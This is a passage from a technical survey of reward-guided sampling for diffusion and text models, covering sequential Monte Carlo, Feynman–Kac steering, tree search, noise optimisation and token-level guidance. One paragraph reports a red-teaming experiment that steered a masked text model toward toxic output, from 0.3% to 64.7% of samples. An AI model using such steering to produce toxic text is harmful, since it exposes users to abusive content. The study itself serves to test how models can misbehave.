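Suppose the draw keeps C once and D three times. By the next check, C scores 2 and the copies of D score 2.5, 1 and 3. Weighting by the full score again would count D's early lead twice, since D has already received extra copies for it. The second weight therefore uses only the *change* in score, which is +1 for C and +0.5, −1 and +1 for the copies of D, giving weights of 2.72, 1.65, 0.37 and 2.72. C now has the same weight as the best copy of D, despite its lower score. The product of the weights over a particle's whole history is $e^2$ for C and $e^3$ for the best copy of D, as the tilted distribution requires.

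### Feynman–Kac steering

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, turned this scheme into a general method called Feynman–Kac (FK) steering. The function that assigns the weight at step $t$ is a *potential*, $G_t$, which may depend on everything that has happened to the particle so far. The potentials have to satisfy one condition:

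$$\prod_{t=T}^{0} G_t = \exp(\lambda r(x_0)).$$

SMC in effect multiplies the prior's probability of each path from noise to finished sample by the product of the potentials along that path. If this product is $e^{\lambda r(x_0)}$, the finished samples follow the tilted distribution in the limit of infinitely many particles.

Many sets of potentials satisfy the condition. Setting them all to 1 except the last gives importance sampling. Let $\hat r_t$ be the reward of the clean estimate at step $t$. The *difference* potential, used in the four-particle example, is $\exp(\lambda(\hat r_t - \hat r_{t+1}))$. The *max* potential is $\exp(\lambda \max_{s \ge t} \hat r_s)$, which uses the particle's best score so far, and a final potential divides out the excess weight. The max potential suits rewards with an upper limit, such as ImageReward, which has a maximum of 2. A particle that reaches the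 maximum early can't improve, so the difference potential no longer raises its weight. But with the max potential, resampling favors high-scoring particles more strongly, which reduces variety.

None of these potentials involves the gradient of the reward. FK steering therefore works with non-differentiable objectives and with discrete diffusion models for text.

For images, Singhal and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion models with ImageReward, using four particles, $\lambda = 10$ and the max potential. They ran 100 steps with a check every 20, and kept the highest-scoring image. HPS in the table is another model of human preferences, which they did not use for steering.

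| Model | Sampling | GenEval | ImageReward | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1 (0.8B parameters) | One sample | 0.510 | 0.37 | 0.253 |
| SD 2.1 | Best-of-4 | 0.617 | 0.89 | 0.263 |
| SD 2.1 | FK, 4 particles | 0.629 | 1.01 | 0.268 |
| SDXL (2.6B parameters) | One sample | 0.557 | 0.87 | 0.289 |
| SDXL, fine-tuned | One sample | 0.581 | 0.86 | 0.296 |
| SDXL | FK, 4 particles | 0.649 | 1.30 | 0.302 |

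The steered 0.8B model beat the fine-tuned 2.6B model on GenEval, the test of prompt fidelity, and took less time (9.1 seconds against 11.5). But best-of-4 also beat the fine-tuned model and accounts for about 90% of the small model's improvement. The larger model still scored higher on HPS, so the result doesn't show that the small model's images were better in general.

FK steering also compared well with gradient guidance. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it scored 0.54 on GenEval in 8.1 seconds, while gradient guidance scored 0.45 in 20 seconds. Combining the two scored 0.56 but took 55 seconds.

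On text, FK steering with four particles performed about as well as best-of-8. With GPT-2's perplexity as the objective, it lowered the perplexity of a text diffusion model, SSD-LM, from 23.2 to 11.0, measured with the larger GPT-2 XL. Best-of-8 reached 11.2. (Lower perplexity means that the language model finds the text more predictable.)

The largest gain came from steering toward a rare attribute. To find out how a model might misbehave, Singhal and colleagues steered MDLM, a text model that fills in masked tokens, toward toxic language. The classifier used for steering labeled 0.3% of samples toxic without guidance, 3.7% with best-of-8 and 64.7% with FK steering and eight particles. A second classifier, not used for steering, labeled 1.9%, 10.8% and 51.7% toxic, so most of the improvement was real, though some was specific to the first classifier.

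It makes sense that FK steering beat best-of-n easily here and only narrowly on images. If each text has a 0.3% chance of being toxic, eight independent samples include a toxic one only about 2.4% of the time, whereas four samples from an image model often include a good one. The toxicity result also relied on better scores for unfinished text, since each score combined several sampled endings instead of using a single estimate. For MDLM, most of the extra computation for these endings came from running the classifier more times.

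### Combining selection with gradients

In plain SMC, the reward has no influence on where a particle moves, only on whether it survives. Wu and colleagues' Twisted Diffusion Sampler (TDS) changes the proposal. Each particle takes a step with plug-in gradient guidance, and the weight then corrects for it:

$$w = \frac{p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{q(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}\, \exp\big(\lambda \hat r_{t-1} - \lambda \hat r_t\big),$$

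where $q$ is the guided step's distribution. If the gradient overshoots and pushes a particle somewhere the prior would rarely go, the fraction is small and the particle is likely to disappear. With a single particle there is nothing to select from, so TDS reduces to ordinary plug-in guidance.

In two-dimensional tests with known answers, the squared error of TDS fell in proportion to $1/k$, whereas extra samples didn't help gradient guidance. When the target was a handwritten 7, gradient guidance mostly produced images that didn't look like one. TDS with 64 particles almost always produced the right digit, as judged by the same classifier that guided it, and even two particles improved accuracy. Applying the weights only once, at the end, worked about as well on the digits, so the guided proposals seem to have mattered more there than the repeated resampling.

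Wu and colleagues also tried a harder problem, building a protein around a given functional fragment. With eight particles and a model not trained for this task, TDS had a higher success rate than the specialised model RFdiffusion on 11 of 24 problems and a lower one on 11. TDS did better mainly on proteins shorter than 100 residues.

*Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025) combines gradients and selection more loosely. Its method, UniCoDe, runs four particles, applies gradients every few steps and selects among the particles every five steps. With an aesthetic predictor as the reward, UniCoDe raised the average score to 1.61 times the unguided level. CoDe, a version without gradients, reached 1.19 times with 40 particles and took more than four times as long.

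UniCoDe's images were also further from the prior. A distance based on image features was 3.1 times its unguided value, compared with 1.9 times for CoDe. One likely reason is that UniCoDe selects by reward alone and leaves out the fraction $p/q$, so the selection does not penalise samples that were pushed too far. When the reward was instead a predictor of which image people prefer for a prompt, UniCoDe scored higher than CoDe and stayed closer to the prior.

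### Selecting within one sample's history

At every step, soft value-based decoding (SVDD) draws $M$ possible next states from one current state, scores their clean estimates and continues from one of them. These particles compete only with each other, so producing ten images takes ten independent searches. *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends an $M$ of 5 to 20, which multiplies the computation by about the same number.

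Li and colleagues argue that SMC loses variety because all its particles compete, while separate searches preserve variety. Singhal and colleagues object that SVDD reduces variety by continuing from a single state at each step. Both points are fair, because separate runs stay independent but each explores narrowly and returns a single sample. SVDD's default setting also always takes the highest-scoring candidate, so it maximises the estimated reward rather than sampling from a tilted distribution with finite $\lambda$.

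SVDD's advantage varied widely between objectives. When the reward was how well a molecule binds to the protein PARP1 in a docking simulation, SVDD's median score was 11.4, compared with 10.0 for best-of-n and 6.9 for SMC. For aesthetic images, SVDD scored 6.14 and best-of-n 6.11. Other methods can also use SVDD and SMC as components. For example, *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) can use either one to control the worst outcomes as well as the average.

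### Infinitely many particles, and four

For FK steering and TDS, the distribution of the weighted particles converges to the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows, under regularity conditions. This holds even if the clean estimate is inaccurate and the intermediate scores are useless, because the potentials still multiply to the correct total. Bias therefore vanishes in the limit, but this result doesn't help in designing a sampler that uses only four particles.

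With infinitely many particles, every valid set of potentials gives the same distribution, but with only a few, the results can differ. With four particles, SD 2.1 had an average GenEval score of 0.616 using the max potential and 0.578 using the difference potential. With eight, the scores were 0.635 and 0.615. The gap between the two potentials shrank on all four models that Singhal and colleagues tested, but didn't disappear.

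With four particles and the settings used in practice, the method also acts as a more efficient best-of-n rather than a sampler for the tilted distribution. At $\lambda = 10$, a lead of half a point in ImageReward multiplies a particle's weight by $e^5$, or about 148, so resampling nearly always favours the leading particle. Returning only the best final particle makes the selection even stronger.

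A small population can also miss whole modes. Selection can favour a better mode that the gradient doesn't reveal, as in the two-mode theorem, but only if at least one particle is already heading there. In *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) used several methods to generate even handwritten digits, and TDS produced too many twos and too few fours.

### Unreliable early scores

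Selection is most valuable early, when it can save the most computation, but the scores are also least reliable then. Jain and colleagues found that, on a simple two-dimensional prior, estimates of the clean sample at the highest noise levels were close to random. Resampling on such scores discards particles more or less by chance, which reduces variety without improving the reward.

Better early scores make a large difference. In Singhal and colleagues' test on ImageNet classes, four particles reached an average probability of 0.59 for the requested class when an ordinary classifier scored the clean estimates. A classifier trained on noisy images raised this to 0.88. Using a classifier trained for this purpose isn't zero-shot, but the gain suggests how much the ordinary classifier's early scores had lowered the probability.

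One zero-shot remedy is *tempering*, which gives the reward little weight at first and increases it as the noise falls. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, built it into a method called DAS. Its intermediate target is

$$p_t(x_t)\, \exp\big(\lambda_t\, r(\hat x_0(x_t))\big),$$

where $\lambda_t$ reaches the full $\lambda$ at the end. A misleading early score then does less harm, and the weights stay more even.

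Diffusion Tree Sampling (DTS) instead corrects early guesses after the fact. It stores partial samples in a tree, where the children of $x_t$ are different random next steps from it. Each round works as follows:

1. Walk down from the root, choosing among children with probability proportional to $e^{\hat V}$, where $\hat V$ is the current estimate of the value function.
2. Add a new child by taking one random denoising step.
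3. Denoise that child to the end and score the finished sample.
4. Update every ancestor, setting $e^{\hat V}$ of each parent to the average $e^{\hat V}$ of its children.

Real rewards thus gradually replace the guessed rewards at the noisy levels, and later rounds benefit from earlier ones. The output converges to the tilted distribution as the number of rounds grows. A variant that searches for a single high-reward sample matched best-of-n on text-to-image generation with as little as one-fifth of the computation. The main drawback is that a tree is harder to run in parallel than a set of particles, because the rounds depend on one another.

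### Collapse onto copies of one particle

After several rounds of resampling, all the surviving particles may descend from a single early one. *VASR* (Shekhar, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this collapse to multinomial resampling, the standard method in SMC, which makes $k$ independent draws. In the four-particle example, C should get 0.90 copies on average, but independent draws leave it with none 36% of the time.

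*Systematic* resampling removes most of this randomness. It lays the particles along a line of length 4, giving each a segment as long as its expected number of copies. It then places four evenly spaced markers along the line, positioned by a single random shift, and each marker produces one copy of the particle it lands on. D, with a segment of 2.44, gets either two or three copies, and C disappears only 10% of the time. In general, a particle's number of copies is always within 1 of its expected value and has a variance of at most 1/4. With multinomial resampling, the variance for a dominant particle can grow in proportion to $k$.

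VASR combines systematic resampling with a rule for how many copies each particle should get on average. Shekhar and colleagues derive the rule by minimising the variance that comes from uncertainty about the particles' futures. They assume this uncertainty is proportional to the exponential of the current score $\hat r$, which makes the expected number of copies proportional to $w e^{\hat r}$, where $w$ is the weight a particle already carries.

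Jain et al. and Shekhar et al. both tested class-conditional generation on CIFAR-10 with a million evaluations of the prior. Their FID values can't be compared with those in the 2024 benchmark, which uses a different scale.

| Method | FID, Jain and colleagues | FID, Shekhar and colleagues | Average log-probability of the class, Shekhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 0.486 | 0.256 | −0.27 |
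| TDS | 0.487 | 0.418 | −0.04 |
| FK steering | 0.313 | 0.241 | −0.18 |
| DAS | 0.241 | 0.205 | −0.54 |
| DTS | 0.195 | 0.180 | −0.30 |
| VASR | – | 0.132 | −0.21 |

TDS scored best on the classifier but had the worst FID of the particle methods, as one would expect if its particles had collapsed onto a few images with high classifier confidence. DAS adds tempering to the components of TDS and roughly halved the FID in both comparisons. VASR did best on CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits, it roughly matched DTS and ran up to 66 times faster. The exact margins may be unreliable, because each comparison comes from the developers of the winning method and the two values for DPS differ by almost a factor of two.

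If the user wants only one good image, losing variety may not matter. For text-to-image generation, Shekhar and colleagues use VASR-MAX, a deliberately biased variant that concentrates the copies on the highest-scoring particle. At large compute budgets, its rewards were within about 3% of those from tree search, and it took roughly a quarter of the time.

### Learning to move the particles

Better resampling can't help much if nearly all the particles are already in poor regions, because one or two particles then have almost all of the total weight. The ideal proposal is Doob's h-transform, which would make all the weights equal, so a single particle would be enough.

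*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) presents a method that tries to learn this ideal proposal in stages. Each stage generates a set of paths, reweights them part of the way toward the tilted distribution, and fits a function that steers the next set. A limit on the KL divergence keeps each stage close to the last, because the full weights would be too uneven to learn from. With the same sampling budget, the method improved the main objectives for both text and images, but the samples were somewhat less varied. The steering function needs training for every new objective, so the method isn't strictly zero-shot.

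### Choosing where the particles start

SMC normally starts its particles from standard Gaussian noise. Oh, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, argue that for demanding prompts, a few particles may all miss the rare starting points that lead toward the requested layout, so the outcome can be decided before selection begins.

An earlier method, Ψ-Sampler by Yoon and colleagues, chooses the starting noise with a random walk. Each proposed move mixes in fresh noise and adds a small step along the reward's gradient. An accept-or-reject test then decides whether to keep the move, so that the walk samples from a distribution proportional to $p(x_T)\exp(\lambda r(\hat x_0(x_T)))$. But the moves have to be small, or the test rejects most of them. A walk that reaches starting noise that puts two of four objects in the right place may therefore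 never reach noise that places all four correctly.

Oh and colleagues' method, PATHS, runs several walks at different temperatures, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8. A walk at temperature $\tau$ uses $\lambda/\tau$ as its guidance strength, so the hotter ones cross low-reward regions easily but don't settle. Every few moves, neighbouring walks may exchange their current noise, with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \exp\left[\lambda\left(\frac{1}{\tau_1} - \frac{1}{\tau_2}\right)(\hat r_2 - \hat r_1)\right]\right),$$

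where walk 1 is the colder one. If the hotter walk has found a better start, the exchange always happens. If its start is one point worse, with $\lambda = 1$ and temperatures 1 and 2, the exchange still happens 61% of the time. SMC then begins from the noise that the coldest walk has collected. On tasks that specified the positions or the number of objects, PATHS outperformed TDS, DAS and Ψ-Sampler.

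How much PATHS helps depends on the sampler. With a memoryless sampler, the finished sample is independent of the starting noise, so no start is better than another. PATHS can help more with recent models that generate an image in a few steps, because the starting noise determines more of the result and the first estimate of the clean image is more reliable.

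## Optimising the starting noise

PATHS looks for good starting noise before a group of particles sets off. With a deterministic sampler, one can also do this for a single sample. The starting noise fixes the finished sample completely, so the whole sampling run is a function $F$, with $x_0 = F(x_T)$. Guidance then becomes a search for noise $z$ that makes $r(F(z))$ high. The search starts from random Gaussian noise and repeats

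$$z \leftarrow z + \ell\,\nabla_z\, r(F(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is the step size. Each round runs the sampler to the end, scores the finished sample and carries the gradient back through every sampling step. The scorer only ever receives finished samples, so the method doesn't need the clean estimate.

The prior also shapes the gradient. One round moves the finished sample by about $\ell J J^\top \nabla r(x_0)$, where $J = \partial F/\partial z$. *D-Flow* (Ben-Hamu, Puny et al., 2024) shows that $J$ combines the covariances $\Sigma_t$ along the sampling path. The same covariances appear when DPS backpropagates through one denoising step, and they suppress changes that are rare under the prior.

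### The cost of differentiating the whole run

Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's activations at every sampling step. In *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) estimate that 50 steps would need nearly a terabyte of memory. Their method, DOODL, uses an invertible sampler, which reconstructs each earlier state from the later one instead of storing it. But that sampler updates two coupled copies of the sample, which doubles the number of network evaluations.

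*DITTO* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2024) keeps an ordinary sampler and uses gradient checkpointing. It stores only the noisy sample at each step and recomputes the activations during the backward pass, which adds one forward pass per step. With 20 sampling steps, each round took 1.9 seconds and 5.0 GB of memory, compared with 4.2 seconds and 8.3 GB for DOODL. At that speed, DITTO's usual 70 rounds take a little over two minutes.

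DITTO steers music generators. Its exact gradients helped most with complicated objectives. It followed a given melody with 83% accuracy, compared with 32% for FreeDoM and 11% without guidance. FreeDoM was slightly better at matching a given musical structure.

D-Flow applies the same idea to flow models and typically takes 5 to 15 minutes per 128×128-pixel image. It also generated molecules whose predicted properties were closer to the requested values than those of molecules from models trained for the task. However, even with exact gradients, only 56–61% of its molecules were chemically stable, compared with 72% for the unguided flow model.

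*How to Guide Your Flow* points out that methods that optimise only the starting noise also can't correct the sample's path later in the run.

### Direct Noise Optimization

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limitation by using a stochastic sampler. Its method, DNO, optimises both the starting noise and the noise added at each of 50 steps, so $z$ now stands for all of these vectors. A deterministic run corresponds to one choice of the added noise, so the highest reachable reward can't be lower than before. In the paper's tests, the reward also rose faster.

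Tang and colleagues prove that each sufficiently small step raises the average reward, unless the gradient is already zero. They assume that $r(F(z))$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. If the gradient at the current noise is $g$, a step of size $\ell$ should raise the reward by $\ell\|g\|^2$, and curvature can take away at most $\frac{1}{2}\ell^2 L\|g\|^2$. Averaging over all starting noises gives

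$$\mathbb{E}[r_{k+1}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[r_k] + \left(\ell - \frac{\ell^2 L}{2}\right)\mathbb{E}\,\|g_k\|^2,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward after $k$ rounds. The guaranteed gain is positive for any $\ell$ below $2/L$.

Progress stops if the reward is flat at the finished sample, if changing the noise no longer changes the sample, or if the reward increases only in directions the sampler can't produce. For example, if the prior generates only points on a horizontal line and the reward is height, no choice of noise helps. The theorem covers only the average reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the samples stay realistic.

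Tang and colleagues tested DNO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three learned predictors of human taste, optimising each one separately. These are their 2024 results, measured on one A800 processor:

| Method | Time per image | Aesthetic score | HPS | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2 seconds | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.1 |
| Best-of-n | 10 minutes | 6.53 | 0.298 | 22.1 |
| DNO | 1 minute | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.3 |
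| DNO | 3 minutes | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.2 |
| DNO | 5 minutes | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.1 |

Three minutes of DNO beat ten minutes of best-of-n on every score. The gradient method LGD did slightly worse than no guidance. Cutting the denoising steps from 50 to 20 made DNO faster, and it then reached an aesthetic score of 6.77 in one minute.

Noise optimisation may lose its advantage over best-of-n on models that generate an image in one step, because drawing more samples from them takes little compute. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared best-of-32 with ReNO, a noise optimiser for one-step models, on SD-Turbo. Both took about 2.5 seconds, and best-of-32 had an aesthetic score of 6.57 and ReNO 6.52.

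### Objectives without gradients

For an objective without a gradient, such as the size of a JPEG file, the simplest method is to perturb the noise at random and estimate the gradient of the whole function $r(F(z))$ from how the score changes. This is slow because the noise has so many dimensions. But the sampler $F$ is differentiable, so only the gradient of $r$ has to be estimated by trial and error.

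One could estimate that gradient by adding random speckle to the finished image, but many scorers behave erratically on speckled images. Tang and colleagues instead perturb the noise and generate complete new images, $x' = F(z + \mu\xi)$, where $\xi$ is Gaussian and $\mu$ is small. Their estimate is the average of

$$\big(r(x') - r(x)\big)\,(x' - x),$$

which they then backpropagate through the sampler. As in Steepest Guidance, better-scoring samples attract the current one and worse ones repel it.

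To first order, this average is $\mu^2 J J^\top \nabla r$, rather than proportional to $\nabla r$ as they describe it, so it favours directions in which the sampler's output varies most. The resulting step still doesn't decrease $r$ to first order. With equal time per round, this method improved both file size and aesthetic score faster than the two simpler ones, although true gradients needed far fewer rounds.

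### Keeping the noise typical

Noise optimisation can produce samples outside the prior's support. In one of Tang and colleagues' tests, the prior generated points on a ring and the reward peaked outside it. After 1,000 rounds, every sample had left the ring. In another test, they rewarded brightness for the prompt "black duck", and the duck turned white within 50 rounds.

Optimising the starting noise can cause large errors, even though every sample still comes from the frozen model. The network learned to denoise Gaussian noise, and the search can find inputs that Gaussian sampling would practically never produce.

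The length of the noise vector is a first check. If $z$ has $d$ independent standard Gaussian entries, each squared entry has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared length $\|z\|^2$ has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. For FLUX, $d$ is 65,536, so the squared length has mean 65,536 and standard deviation of about 362. The length itself is about 256, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Almost all Gaussian noise therefore lies in a thin shell of radius about 256.

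The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, yet it is extremely atypical. There is very little volume near zero, and the volume at distance $\rho$ grows like $\rho^{d-1}$. Multiplying this by the Gaussian density gives the density of the length,

$$p(\rho) \propto \rho^{d-1} e^{-\rho^2/2},$$

which peaks at $\sqrt{d-1}$. Penalising $\frac{1}{2}\|z\|^2$, the usual negative log-density, would thus pull the noise toward a bad input. When Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion all zeros, the image contained nothing recognisable. DOODL rescales the noise to its original length after each round, and D-Flow can add $-\log p(\|z\|)$ as a penalty.

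A vector can have the right length and still be atypical. Tang and colleagues built one by repeating a quarter-length piece of Gaussian noise four times, and it produced a poor image. DNO therefore also checks for patterns among the entries. It cuts $z$ into $m$ pieces $z_i$ of length $k$, usually 2, and computes

$$M_1 = \left\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i\right\|, \qquad M_2 = \left\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i z_i^\top - I\right\|.$$

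For true Gaussian noise, the pieces should average to nearly zero and have a covariance close to the identity, so both numbers should be small. Known inequalities bound the probability that such noise produces values at least as large as those observed, and for $M_1$ the bound is $2e^{-mM_1^2/2k}$. With FLUX's dimension and $k=2$, shifting every entry by just 0.035 gives $M_1 \approx 0.05$ and a bound of about 3 in a billion.

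Reordering the entries of Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, so the checks should also pass after any shuffle. As a detector, DNO takes the lowest bound over 100 random shuffles. As a penalty, it adds the average log of the two bounds, $p_1$ and $p_2$, to the reward:

$$\max_z \; r(F(z)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffles}}\big[\log p_1 + \log p_2\big].$$

In the brightness tests, this *probability regularisation* slightly slowed the rise in reward and kept the images much closer to their prompts. It made less difference with the aesthetic score, but still stopped two other preference scores from falling.

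In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) instead look for patterns in the noise's frequency spectrum, which should be flat on average. On a one-step FLUX model, their penalty gave better results than earlier penalties, including DNO's.

### MIRA's objection

In October 2025, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argued that no constraint on the noise is enough. Their proposition states that closeness in noise doesn't imply closeness in the distribution of images. The proof replaces the diffusion model with a chain of $T$ linear steps,

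$$x_{t-1} = \theta x_t + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

with $|\theta| > 1$. Starting from $x_T = z$, the result is Gaussian with mean $\theta^T z$, and its variance doesn't depend on $z$. Two starting values $z_1$ and $z_2$ then give output distributions with divergence

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z_1-z_2)^2.$$

For a long chain with $\sigma = 1$ and starting values that differ by 0.1, this is about 0.001 when $\theta = 1.1$ and 0.5 when $\theta = 10$. It has no upper limit as $\theta$ grows.

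The proposition is correct, but it doesn't quite address DNO. For any fixed model of this kind, the divergence still goes to zero as the two noises approach each other. DNO only requires the optimised noise to look like typical noise, not to stay near the original, and two independent draws both look typical even though they are far apart.

DNO's checks can miss a shift in one direction, and the search will find such a shift if the reward depends on that direction. Suppose the search moves a FLUX noise vector 5 units at right angles to itself. The vector's length rises only from 256 to 256.05, and its entries change very little on average, but Gaussian noise reaches 5 units in any given direction only about once in 3.5 million draws.

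Zhai and colleagues propose to penalise the change in the images directly. Their objective is

$$r(x_0) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_0 \mid z)\,\|\,p(x_0 \mid z_0)\big),$$

where $z_0$ is the original noise. Since they can't compute this divergence, they bound it by the divergence between whole sampling paths and approximate that by

$$S(z_0) - S(z), \qquad S(z) = \sum_t \sigma_t^2\,\|s(x_t \mid z)\|^2,$$

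where $s$ is the model's score. The approximation is loose. It can be negative, which a true divergence can't. The algorithm also computes $S(z_0)$ once and holds it constant, so it drops out of the gradient, and the penalty simply pushes $S(z)$ up. In the experiments, MIRA optimises the noise at every step, as DNO does, which leaves no randomness from which a distribution $p(x_0 \mid z)$ could arise. The penalty is better understood as a heuristic than as a KL constraint.

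It did keep the images closer to the prior. The table shows results for simple animal prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the aesthetic score as the reward. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. For the last column, GPT-4o chose between each method's image and an unguided one.

| Method | Time per image | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Preferred to unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
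| DNO, regularised | 5 minutes | 9.04 | 22.96 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5 minutes | 5.65 | 25.96 | 60% |

MIRA's images were closer to the unguided images than DNO's were, with a CMMD (a distance between sets of images) of 0.063 compared with 0.281. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 80% of the time. On the larger model SDXL, with a different reward, MIRA's images were preferred only 56% of the time.

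So DNO's very high scores did not mean better pictures, even with its regularisation. The evidence for MIRA's penalty is weaker. MIRA raised the aesthetic score only from 5.37 without guidance to 5.65, while best-of-50 reached 6.11 in under two minutes. In Tang and colleagues' tests, DNO passed 5.65 within one minute, and stopping it there might also have kept the images close to the prior. Zhai and colleagues didn't compare DNO and MIRA at equal reward. They also told GPT-4o to avoid vivid colours and heavy sharpening, which are typical faults of DNO's images.

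### Which distribution the samples follow

The distribution of the optimised noise depends on the step size and the number of rounds. In the running Gaussian example, the deterministic sampler returns its starting noise, so $F(z) = z$. With a step size of $\ell = 0.1$, each round closes a fifth of the gap between the sample and the reward's peak at 3. After five rounds, the samples have mean 2.02 and variance 0.11. The tilted distribution with $\lambda = 1$ has nearly the same mean but a variance of 0.33. With more rounds, every sample converges to 3.

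Those five rounds send a starting value $y$ to about $2 + y/3$, which is the Wasserstein solution with $c = 1/2$. So stopping early moves samples instead of reweighting them, and a penalty on the noise doesn't change that. Suppose the search maximises $r(z) - \frac{1}{2}z^2$, which is the log-density of the tilt up to a constant. Every run then converges to 2, the tilt's peak. DNO's and MIRA's penalties likewise change where the search goes, but don't make its results follow the tilt.

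A distribution over noise that does produce the tilt exists:

$$q^*(z) \propto \mathcal{N}(z; 0, I)\,\exp\big(\lambda r(F(z))\big).$$

Each noise vector gets the same extra weight as the sample it produces, so passing $q^*$ through the frozen sampler gives exactly the tilted distribution. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) and Shin and colleagues both prove this. The remaining task is to sample from $q^*$ instead of climbing to its peak. One standard way is Langevin sampling, a random walk like Ψ-Sampler's but without the accept-or-reject test:

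$$z \leftarrow z + \ell\,\big(\lambda \nabla_z r(F(z)) - z\big) + \sqrt{2\ell}\;\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

In the Gaussian example, small steps and many rounds give the correct $\mathcal{N}(2, 1/3)$. The fresh noise $\xi$ also keeps the vector from collapsing to zero in high dimensions. But every round still requires a full sampling run and its gradient, and the walk can get stuck in one mode, as Ψ-Sampler's walk can.

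Shin and colleagues train a second network to sample directly from an approximation of $q^*$. The network matched the rewards of per-sample search with 16 to 549 times less compute at inference, but it must be retrained for each objective, so the method is not zero-shot.

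## Text and other discrete data

Guided image samplers add a little of the gradient to $x_t$, which gives another noisy image slightly closer to the goal. Text cannot be changed this gradually, because a language model picks tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list with nothing between the entries. The model represents each token internally as a vector, so one can calculate a gradient for that vector, but the shifted vector usually matches no token. Rounding to the nearest token undoes a small shift, and a large shift replaces the token with one that may not fit the sentence.

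The clean estimate is also hard to use with text. Suppose a text will end in either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. The average of the two is a table of probabilities, with "New" and "Los" equally likely for the first word and "York" and "Angeles" equally likely for the second. A scorer that takes text as input can't use this table, and drawing each word from it separately gives "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

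Reweighting still works, because it only changes how often the model chooses each token.

### The exact rule for one token at a time

Let $x_{1:i}$ be the first $i$ tokens of a text, and let $h$ be the average weight of its possible completions under the prior:

$$h(x_{1:i}) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(x)} \,\big|\, x_{1:i}\big].$$

To find how often texts from the tilted distribution begin with $x_{1:i}$, add up the tilted probabilities of all its completions. The sum is

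$$p^*(x_{1:i}) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x_{1:i})\, h(x_{1:i}).$$

Dividing this by the same expression for the first $i-1$ tokens removes $Z$ and gives the rule for the next token:

$$p^*(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}) = p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\, \frac{h(x_{1:i})}{h(x_{1:i-1})}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only makes the probabilities add up to one. The rule is Doob's h-transform again, with a partial text in place of a noisy image. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) derives it in this form.

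Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every text has length two. The prior starts with A 80% of the time. After A it produces B 5% of the time, and after B it produces another B 80% of the time. The reward is 1 for texts that end in B and 0 for the rest, and $\lambda = 2.4$, so a text ending in B has a weight of about 11.

| Text | Prior | Weight | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 76% | 1 | 25.3% |
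| AB | 4% | 11 | 14.7% |
| BA | 4% | 1 | 1.3% |
| BB | 16% | 11 | 58.7% |

Applying the rule one token at a time gives the probabilities in the last column of the table. The average weights are $h(A) = 0.95 + 0.05 \times 11 = 1.5$ and $h(B) = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 11 = 9$. For the first token, the products are $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$ and $0.2 \times 9 = 1.8$, so the guided model starts with B 60% of the time instead of 20%. After B, it generates a second B with probability $0.8 \times 11/9$, or 97.8%, so the probability of BB is $0.6 \times 0.978$, or 58.7%.

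Calculating $h$ this way is infeasible with real vocabularies. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so there are around $10^{94}$ possible texts of only 20 tokens. The pretrained model gives the next-token probability directly, and the methods below differ in what they use for the second factor.

### Pushing the hidden states

Tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly, so the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) makes small changes inside the network instead. GPT-2 stores vectors called keys and values for each token it processes, and later predictions depend on earlier tokens only through these vectors. Because the vectors are continuous, a small change to them slightly changes the probabilities of the next token.

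For a topic, Dathathri and colleagues supply a list of words $w_1, \dots, w_k$ and follow the gradient of

$$\log \sum_{j=1}^{k} p(w_j \mid x_{1:i}),$$

the log-probability that the next token comes from the list. This is a short-sighted substitute for $h$, because it ignores everything after the next token. The push still has wider effects. It also raises the probability of related words that aren't on the list, whereas adding a fixed bonus to the listed words can't do this.

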